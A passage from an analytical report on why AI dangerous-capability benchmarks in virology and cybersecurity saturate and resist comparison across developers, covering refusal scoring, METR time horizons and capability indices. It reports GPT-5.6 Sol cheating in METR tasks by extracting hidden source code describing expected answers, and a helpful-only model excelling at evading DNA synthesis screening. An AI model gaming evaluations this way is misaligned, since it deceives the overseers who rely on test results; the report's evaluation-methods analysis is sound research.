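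The exact share of saturated tests depends on how they estimated the noise. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large tests wouldn't dominate the results. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their method gives an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.05, which counts as low. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, although most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking of tests from least to most saturated changed far less, so their data are better evidence for the ranking than for the exact share. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since reused the index with the same settings, so it has the same weakness.

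The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it counts any tight cluster of top models as close to the ceiling. Scores on some of the 29 tests may only have stagnated.

The study did not cover dangerous capability evaluations, but two of its findings are relevant to them. Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this is arithmetic, because the index divides by an error that shrinks as the test grows, but it is still a concern for tests with only 41 or 60 tasks. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the 60 tests were private. Secrecy can stop models from memorising the answers, but it does not make the questions harder for a model that can solve them without memorising.

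Some evidence suggests that expert-written tests last longer, as they were less saturated than other tests of comparable age. This is encouraging for biology, where developers rely heavily on specialists. But even among tests less than two years old, 42.9% could already no longer separate the best models. The share was higher among tests more than five years old, at 54.5%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

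### What a shared rating still tells us

A rating works like a test with only a few possible scores, so we can calculate how much information it gives. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rating that splits a group of models evenly in two gives one bit about each model. If nine out of ten models share a rating, it gives about 0.47 bits per model on average. If all of them share it, it gives no information that helps tell them apart, because anyone could name a model's rating without knowing anything else about the model.

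OpenAI's ratings of its 2026 models help rank them by capability in cybersecurity but not in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna High, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical. There are 720 ways to rank six models from least to most capable. If the ratings are correct, the three Critical models must all rank above the three High ones, which leaves 36 possible rankings. In biology, OpenAI rates all six models High, so all 720 rankings remain possible.

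A shared rating can still be informative about the group, depending on how the models got it. If every model demonstrated the ability, the rating sets a lower limit on how capable each one is, much as a perfect score does. If the developer merely could not show that any of them was below the threshold, the rating sets no lower limit, and some, all or none of the models may have crossed it.

The value of a default designation also depends on how many harmless models the tests can clear. For example, a developer might test 100 models, of which 20 have crossed a threshold, and give the higher rating to every model that passes. If all 20 pass, along with half of the other 80, then 60 models get the rating and a third of them have crossed the threshold. The rating is imprecise, but a model that has it is more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random from the 100.

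Now suppose the models improve until all 100 pass the test, but still only 20 have crossed the threshold. All 100 get the higher rating, and a fifth of them are dangerous, the same share as in the whole population. The default designation is now uninformative about the group as well as about individual models. A demonstrated ability would still be informative, because a model that has built a working attack on a hardened browser has shown that it can, however many other models can too.

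## Can developers still be compared with one another?

Each developer rates its models on its own scale, so models from different companies can be compared only on tests that both companies run. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic share only two. OpenAI has four tests for its High threshold and Anthropic has three kinds of automated test for CB-1, but only SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, is on both lists. In the one test they share for OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2, the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble.

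### One test, eight scores

The table gives the VCT scores that the two companies published in September 2026, along with SecureBio's own result for Astra. Both companies have released newer models since.

| Model | Who ran the test, and how | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, no adjustment for refusals | 55.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio, refused questions left out | 57.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, refusals counted as correct | 63.11% |
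| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, updated version of the test | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, updated version | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, older version | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, updated version | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, older version | 59% |

Whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 scores higher on virology depends on the scoring method. Astra is two points behind on its unadjusted score, level on SecureBio's score, and five points ahead if refusals count as correct answers. The method affects scores at least as much as the choice of model does. Astra's highest and lowest scores are 7.3 points apart, while the best and worst of Anthropic's three models are four points apart on the updated test.

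Anthropic's models even rank differently on the older and newer versions of its test, which it updated to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by three points on the older version and trails it by four on the newer one. Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and doesn't think the deviations reflect meaningful differences in CB-1 capability. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a model beats the average expert's 22.1%, since every score in the table is more than double that, but it doesn't help anyone rank the models.

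Some of the movement is probably noise. If two models got different results on a fifth of the 322 questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about √(0.20/322), or 2.5 percentage points. A gap of less than about five points could then easily be due to chance, and all the gaps between Anthropic's models are smaller than that. Running the test many times averages out the variation in a model's answers, but a different model might still score higher on another 322 questions.

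Refusals don't fully explain the differences between Astra's three scores either. OpenAI's two scores differ by 7.33 points, which corresponds to about 24 refused questions. If OpenAI left those questions out, as SecureBio does, its result would be 55.78 / 92.67, or 60.2%. SecureBio got 57.8%. The remaining 2.4-point gap may be due to SecureBio having tested a pre-release version of Astra, to the two testers disagreeing about which answers were refusals, or to chance.

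### How refusals change a ranking

Refusals matter much more on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions. Astra's score is 63.3% unadjusted, 86.4% with the refused questions left out, and 90.0% with refusals counted as correct, so whether it is above the 80% threshold depends on how refusals are counted. If another developer's model refused nothing and scored 80%, nobody could tell from these figures whether Astra could have answered more or fewer questions correctly than that model.

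OpenAI's adjustment makes sense for a company that wants to avoid underestimating its own model. It works badly for comparing developers because a model gains points by refusing questions it could not have answered. If a developer trained its model to refuse every question, the adjusted score would be 100%.

Leaving out refused questions creates a different problem, because the remaining questions may be unusually easy. SecureBio ran into this when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on especially worrying viruses. GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4, released almost a year earlier, scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. SecureBio marks such results with a warning, without which the older model would look more dangerous based on less than a tenth of the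 questions.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 often said it could not help and then suggested a safer alternative that contained part of the answer. On one task it said this in every run and still earned points. To correct for refusals, SecureBio discards the score from any run with a refusal statement, but a tester who graded only the answer's content would have given the model credit.

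### Versions, tools and attempts

A developer can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only model, but the companies use such models at different points. Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran its tests for the High threshold on a model that refuses, then adjusted the scores. The 58% for Mythos 5.1 in the table above may therefore come from a model that rarely refused, while Astra's scores come from a model that did refuse.

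A model's test result can depend on which version is tested. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the helpful-only version of Sol got the highest score yet on a test of evading the screening systems of DNA synthesis companies. The version intended for release refused the task outright.

Removing refusals does not always raise the score, though. In one of OpenAI's new tests for the Critical threshold, the model predicts how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored 0.42, its helpful-only version 0.45, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.43, so Astra ranks slightly above or below Sol depending on the version. In another test, on how mutations change the function of a human protein, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35, lower than the ordinary version's 0.40.

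Scores also depend on the software a model runs in. SecureBio's main results for Sol come from running it inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. SecureBio also reports results without Codex, including about 54% on the VCT. A tester who compared one company's model inside its own agent software with another company's model in a plain chat would partly be comparing the software.

Even tests with the same name may use different tasks. When SecureBio had models rebuild published biological AI models, a helpful-only version of Astra scored 83% and Sol scored 69% on the same six tasks. But SecureBio's earlier report on Sol gave an average of 82%, probably for a different set of tasks. Comparing that figure with Astra's 83% would make the two models look about equal.

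The VCT may have changed in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the safety practices of nine AI companies, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 SecureBio questions. OpenAI used 322 for Astra, and SecureBio also used 322 in its own test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's scores for the two models may therefore come from slightly different tests.

Finally, testers score repeated attempts differently. SecureBio averages at least ten runs on the VCT, while OpenAI gives full credit on ExploitBench if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 17% of its attempts, independently each time, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 61% of the time. One tester could therefore report 17% and another 61% for the same model.

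### Two thresholds for the same questions

OpenAI's indicative threshold on the VCT is 31% and Anthropic's is 22.1%, so a score of 25% would be a warning sign at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

In practice, the choice between the two thresholds stopped mattering for frontier models some time ago. Every model in the table exceeds both by more than 20 points. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, and its predecessor, o1, scored 35%.

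Comparing how far each model exceeds its own developer's threshold can still be misleading. Mythos 5.1 is 35.9 points above Anthropic's threshold, and Astra's unadjusted score is 24.8 points above OpenAI's. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 looks more dangerous by 11 points, although the two models' scores are only about two points apart.

The people whose scores underlie both thresholds also worked under different conditions from the models. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test, the virologists had internet access and answered questions in their own areas of expertise. The models answer questions from every area. An average expert who had to answer all 322 questions would probably score lower, so 22.1% likely overestimates what a single virologist knows.

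Developers also give the VCT different weight. SecureBio found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first frontier model to outperform every expert who took the test, and that GPT-5.5 was the second. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High. The Future of Life Institute records that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold, because the model still failed to give sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages of an attack. Both decisions are defensible, but someone who took the ratings as a ranking would put GPT-5.5 well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the VCT results don't support.

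### Telling a ceiling from a mismatch

Two models can be hard to compare because both score at or near a test's maximum, or because their developers tested them in different ways. The published scores may look the same in both cases, but having the developers use the same methods helps only in the second.

The best example of a ceiling on the VCT is from 2025, when OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format now in use, where several statements can be correct, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI had tested both models in the same way, so differences in testing could not explain the tie. But OpenAI's test also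 had slightly different questions from SecureBio's, so the format may not fully explain why the gap appeared later.

The VCT in its current format shows little sign of a ceiling. SecureBio's scores for successive OpenAI models rose from 44% for o3 to 52% for GPT-5.5, about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so 52% was not the test's effective maximum. Astra and Mythos 5.1 are therefore hard to compare mainly because they were tested with different methods, and also because a test of this size is noisy.

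However, testers can create a ceiling by how they report a score. According to the VCT announcement, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them, which is the highest possible result on this measure. Any better model would also be in the 100th percentile, even if it answered many more questions correctly. A developer that published only the percentile would hide a difference that the test had measured.

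Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a Claude model could tie with it but never beat it, even if Anthropic copied OpenAI's method exactly. OpenAI also changed its scoring and the software that runs the test between Sol and Astra, which raised scores slightly. Using the same scoring and software for every model would make the results fairer, but would still leave no room to score above Astra.

OpenAI regained headroom by building an internal version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra clearly outperforms Sol on it, so OpenAI can again tell its own models apart. But the Astra card includes no Claude results from this version, so outsiders have lost a way to compare models from different companies.

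Biology testing is moving in the same direction. OpenAI's three new tests for the Critical threshold use unpublished data from its scientific collaborators, and Anthropic's RNA design task uses unpublished sequences. Unpublished data is useful because a model cannot have memorised it. But other developers can't run these tests without help from the data's owner, so each company ends up with its own tests, suited to its own models.

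### Can the virus-shell task settle it?

The virus-shell task seems to avoid this problem. Dyno Therapeutics provides it to both companies, the task's data are unpublished, and no model has a perfect score. The task uses adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Given altered versions of the virus's protein shell, called the capsid, the model predicts which will assemble properly.

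The companies have set up the task very differently, though.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capsids with known results to learn from | 5,000 | None |
| Capsids to predict | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Web search | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Ordinary processor | High-end graphics processor |
| What the model predicts | How well each capsid packages | Whether each capsid packages |
| Measure | Spearman correlation | AUROC |
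| Indicative threshold | 0.600 | The score of ESM-2, a protein language model |
| Result | Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold | Mythos 5.1 scored above the threshold |

The two thresholds in the last row are too far apart to show that Mythos 5.1 is better at designing viruses than Astra. Anthropic tests whether a model can beat ESM-2, a freely available program trained on protein sequences, by reasoning alone. On OpenAI's version of the task, a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288. Astra scores nearly twice that but still falls short, because OpenAI set its threshold at more than double the ESM-2 score. We also can't conclude that Astra would pass Anthropic's test, because Astra had 5,000 examples to learn from and Mythos 5.1 had none.

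The scores can't be converted into each other either. Spearman correlation measures how closely the predicted ranking of the capsids matches the real one, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen working capsid higher than a randomly chosen non-working one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The same model could score perfectly on Anthropic's measure, AUROC, and poorly on OpenAI's, Spearman correlation. A model that separates working capsids from failures perfectly but orders the capsids within each group at random would have an AUROC of 1. Its Spearman correlation would be about 3p(1−p), where p is the share of capsids that work. That is 0.75 when half of them work and 0.27 when one in ten does.

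Anthropic's own results also show how much the set-up matters. Mythos 5.1 did best of all Anthropic's models when they had to rely on reasoning alone, but Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 when they could train on a public collection of AAV sequences. Anthropic found that both models reasoned well about the potentially misleading data, and it does not think Mythos 5.1 has become less capable.

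The two companies' results are hard to compare here because their test set-ups differ. Even a shared set-up might not separate their best models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 0.53 on OpenAI's version. Testing Claude on that version could help show whether the limit lies in the task or in OpenAI's models.

### What outside reviewers could compare

Several outside groups have tried to compare developers using what the companies publish. For the most part, they ended up comparing the documents.

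The Future of Life Institute had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute could compare whether each company tests for biological risks, uses outside testers and runs trials with human participants. It could also check whether a company had tested the version of a model it released. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested the released versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while Google DeepMind had modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests, though it described the changes. But a good grade for testing doesn't show how dangerous the model is, since a company could earn one by carefully documenting a very dangerous model. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

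Its grades do not separate the leaders by much, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed transparency and did not evaluate the models. They concluded that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test material in its training data. However, outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depend on internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry.

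Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, showing how much information a reader would need to match the methods. All three reports included some version of the VCT, but only Google gave margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. None fully described how the testers got the best performance out of the model. The reports have since changed, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's September 2026 results show that publishing more detail doesn't by itself make the methods match.

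More detail also makes the reports harder to use. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, and tried to condense the most useful parts to the size of a trading card. They found relatively little clean evidence directly comparing different companies' models. Companies chose different tests, and when they chose the same one, they often used different tools, subsets of tasks or levels of effort. They also found that scores on several familiar tests were clustering near the maximum. A reader who sees two similar scores therefore has to work out whether differences in testing or a test that has become too easy is responsible.

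Running the models directly avoids some of this. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that LatchBio, an outside tester, ran the same disease surveillance tasks on Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found Grok behind Opus and ahead of Sol. But outside testers can only measure what a developer lets them use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards blocked some test questions, and testers could either count these as failures or send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis got answers from Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks. Its score for Fable 5 therefore partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was not available to the public for testing.

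## Can the growth of dangerous capabilities still be tracked?

A developer that compares its new model with its own earlier ones avoids many of these problems, because it can run the same test the same way each time. But to measure growth, it needs a test that stays informative through several generations of models, and few tests do.

As models approach a test's maximum score, growth in their capabilities seems to slow, even if it hasn't. The developer then switches to a harder test, on which the same models score much lower, so a new trend line starts near the bottom. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a chart of separate lines that nobody can join into a long-term trend, because each measures something different.

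A developer can put scores from an old test and a new one on the same scale if one model takes both. Suppose a model solves 88% of the old test and 27% of the new one. In the simplest version of item response theory, its ability is 2 logits above the difficulty of the old tasks and 1 logit below that of the new ones, so the new tasks are 3 logits harder. This works badly if the model scores near the old test's maximum, because its ability estimate then has a large error that carries over into every comparison between the two tests. Older models can take the new test instead, but a model that solves none of the new tasks is no more useful for this than one that solves all of the old ones.

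### The break in OpenAI's cybersecurity scores

OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests once showed a clear trend. GPT-5 solved 27% of the challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. If the challenges were equally difficult, that was a gain of about 2.1 logits in three months.

In July 2026 OpenAI got a score of 96.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a different set of challenges, the 63 that GPT-5.3 Codex had rarely solved. These were almost certainly harder, so comparing this score with the previous one understates the gain. The comparison gives 2.2 logits over the eight months to July, which would mean that growth had fallen to well under half its earlier pace. The scores can't show how much larger the real gain was.

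By September, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications, because both were saturated. GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, one of their successors, as soon as it took the test, although a change in scoring and the model's familiarity with old vulnerabilities may have helped.

OpenAI could try to link the retired challenges to ExploitBench through Sol, but the link would be weak. Sol failed only about two of the 63 challenges, so the standard error of its ability estimate is about 0.7 logits. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.4 logits, or two thirds of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

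| Models compared | Test and scores | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Capture the flag, 27% and 76% | A rate of growth |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Capture the flag, 76% and 96.7%, on different challenges | That ability rose, but not by how much |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, with Astra at 100% | At most, that Astra is ahead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench with newer flaws, Astra far ahead | The size of the gap between these two models |
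| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber, 34 and 86 of 226 | A rate of growth |

The version of ExploitBench that uses newer vulnerabilities is a fairer test because OpenAI chose ones that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised. But OpenAI built this version in summer 2026, so its results start a separate trend line.

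FrontierCyber gives the best recent estimate of the growth rate. Assuming its challenges are independent and equally hard, Astra leads Sol by about 1.2 logits, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.7. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, so the test has plenty of room to measure further gains.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained about 0.7 logits a month over GPT-5 in 2025, and Astra gained about 0.6 a month over Sol in 2026. These rates are similar, but a logit on one test need not equal a logit on another. If a test's tasks range from very easy to very hard, an improvement mainly affects the few tasks near the model's own level, so the overall score moves less. The 2026 gain could therefore reflect much faster growth than the 2025 gain.

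A test can also be too hard to measure growth precisely. On OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench, in which models attack software similar to what the company uses internally, Sol solved one of 22 challenges and Astra solved ten. Astra is clearly better, but because Sol solved only one, the gap could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 5 logits.

### How METR measures growth across different tests

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a measure designed to outlast any one set of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too, so human working time can serve as a common scale of difficulty.

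METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has the form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The formula is the same as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR can therefore add harder tasks without starting a new trend line, provided it times people on them in the same way.

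A model's horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and its chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the strongest models could complete tasks of a little under two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

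### When a model solves the longest tasks

The curve needs failures as well as successes. METR can tell that a model's horizon is not very long if it fails many short tasks, but has little evidence of where the model's ability ends if it solves most of the longest ones.

METR (2026) tried to prevent this in January by enlarging its set from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. About three weeks later, it published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a measurement that METR's David Rein called "extremely noisy." According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR could no longer bracket its ability.

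The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model equals about 15 months of growth. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

As the tasks run out, the choice of statistical method also matters more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Because the effect was uneven, it changed the slope of the trend as well as its height. The change was small, since 20% is little more than a month's growth if horizons double every four months.

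Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that METR's tasks have plenty of headroom if testers require 80% or 95% success. An estimate in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports him, putting Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range METR can measure. METR has also found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the 80% horizon could stand in for the 50% horizon for a while. But METR cannot keep raising the required success rate, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

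High reliability also matters less for some dangers than for ordinary work. An attacker who can retry freely and has a 50% chance of success each time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The 80% line may therefore describe the risk less well, even if it has more headroom, unless failed attempts alert the defender.

### When a model cheats

METR ran into a different problem, cheating, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more of it in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

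| How METR counts cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the upper limit rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

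METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It used scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. That is a reasonable way to assess one model when direct measurement fails, but it can't help establish whether growth has sped up, because it assumes the earlier trend continued.

### The November 2026 time horizons

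METR regained some headroom in November by adding harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is probably more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If that holds for the November estimate, the doubling time is between about 3.2 and 4.0 months.

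Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves a line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

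The new headroom may not last long. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so METR would soon need tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. It would also have to pay people to do these tasks, or rely on estimates of how long they would take.

Tasks without checkable answers leave models more room to improve but do not yet show as clear a trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If no model ever designs a useful evaluation, the design task can't show whether models are getting closer to doing so.

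### Anthropic's capability index

Another way to track a trend over a long period is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models on one scale using a method similar to item response theory. A model doesn't have to be run on every test, as long as enough models have been run on overlapping sets of tests. When the newest models all score near the top of an old test, harder tests can still separate them.

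Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, and also applies it to unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this kind of internal evidence to estimate how quickly the company's models are improving. METR's best guess is that progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). The AECI itself rose about 1.9 times as fast, according to Naam.

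The estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Adding the internal models makes that hard to argue, and raises the estimated change in slope from about 1.7 to 1.9. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

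A steeper slope means faster growth only if a point represents the same amount of ability all along the scale. One way to check this is to compare the index with another measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If the rule also holds for the newest models, then when the index rises twice as fast, the time horizon should double in half the time.

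The index also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but it says few tests cover a wide enough range of models. It also warns that the acceleration may be weaker where answers are hard to check. Developers can train models more easily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

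A single index is a poor substitute for measuring a particular danger. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's card, the two models scored nearly the same on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (66.5% for Sol and 65.9% for Astra), and Astra scored lower than Sol on another SecureBio test (61.6% compared with 67.6%). A general index would give each model one number, which could not reflect both the large gain in hacking and the lack of one on these biology questions.

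### Which dangerous capabilities still have a trend line

AI self-improvement has the best trend line, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and machine learning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds direct evidence from research work. It estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Neither series is near its ceiling.

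Naam thinks the METR trend greatly exaggerates what models can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas the lengths projected from benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than those projections.

Whether real work confirms the trend depends on the success rate one chooses. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two ranges of task length gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, because they extend the curve to much shorter tasks than the data cover. They suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more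 reliable at short ones. Researchers may also have given agents different kinds of task as the agents improved, which would affect both results.

In cybersecurity, the recent tests have enough headroom to measure growth, but they have few data points so far. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, both compare Sol with Astra. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Two data points give a rate of growth, but it takes at least three to show whether growth is speeding up.

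The UK AI Security Institute has a longer series of measurements. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute had tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks that year, so its hardest tasks could still measure improvement. But the estimate predates Sol, Astra and Mythos, so it provides a baseline for 2026 but doesn't measure current growth. METR's 3.6-month estimate can't replace it because it combines cyber tasks with other software work.

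Biology has one series of scores long enough to be useful, SecureBio's results on the Virology Capabilities Test. The gain of about 14 points from o3 to Astra is too large to be noise. Scores rose eight points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5, then six in the next five months. The pace seems to have increased, but errors of a few points in each score could easily explain the difference. SecureBio also has a second version of the test, on which Astra scored 57.7%. Testing more models on both versions would allow the series to continue if the original saturates.

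Knowledge of virology is only part of the danger, and scores on other biological tests changed differently. Astra did much better than Sol at rebuilding published biological AI models. On OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold, the score for predicting the effects of protein mutations rose from 0.30 to 0.40, but the scores for virus shells and coronavirus cell entry barely changed. Scores on these tests can still rise, but three of the four are new and have no earlier trend for comparison. OpenAI has no separate trend line for chemical weapons because it uses the biological results as indicators for chemistry too.

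## Would anyone notice a model crossing a new line?

To notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer needs one test that models below the threshold fail and models above it pass, but it does not need a trend line. If such a test exists for the next threshold, it does little harm when the tests for a lower one saturate. If none exists, the developer has to rely on judgement, on incidents, or on working out afterwards what happened. Developers were in all of these situations in 2026.

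### How OpenAI established that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turning them into working exploits, at every level of severity, without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

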